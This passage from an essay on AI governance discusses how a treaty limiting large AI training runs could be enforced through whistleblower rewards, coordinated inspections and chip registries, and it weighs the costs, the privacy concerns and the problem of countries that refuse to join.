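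**Whistleblower rewards** become more useful as a run grows. Someone on the operator's staff may know every site, while each provider knows only its own. If 50 people know about a secret run and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Rewards would raise each person's chance of reporting. In a run where contributors don't know each other or the purpose of the work, fewer people would have anything to report.

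**Coordinated inspections** would happen at several sites at once, before the operator can move any checkpoints. Governments would have to agree beforehand on who may enter, what inspectors may read and who decides, because they would have no time to negotiate during the emergency.

### Cost, privacy and countries that refuse

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would delay useful AI, hurt companies and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They consider this worthwhile because they think even a 10 percent risk of human extinction is unacceptable. Someone who doubts that risk will not be convinced, but could still support a registry and a plan for joint inspections, which would be far less disruptive than stopping AI development for decades.

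The privacy objection is harder to answer. Inspectors might steal trade secrets, and a government with a list of chips and researchers could use it against its critics. Baker and colleagues propose limiting checks to very large projects, using technology that keeps code and data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, since a handful of people might control the most powerful AI. Even if they are right, a government would be no less likely to abuse the list. They exclude ordinary computers, whose monitoring they call morally undesirable, so their proposal would do little to stop training on a network of home machines.

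Scher and colleagues argue that chips already in use are worth tracking down because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are responding to critics who think the effort is pointless because newer chips will soon provide most of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's figures support Scher and colleagues. Less than 1 percent of the world's chips would be enough for a run the size of Grok 4, so even a registry that covered 99 percent could miss enough for such a run.

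A country that refuses to take part could host the nodes that others disconnect. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. For countries outside their proposed treaty, they recommend withholding chips and manufacturing equipment, then imposing sanctions, and finally considering other ways to disrupt a dangerous project. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist and suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement in stages.
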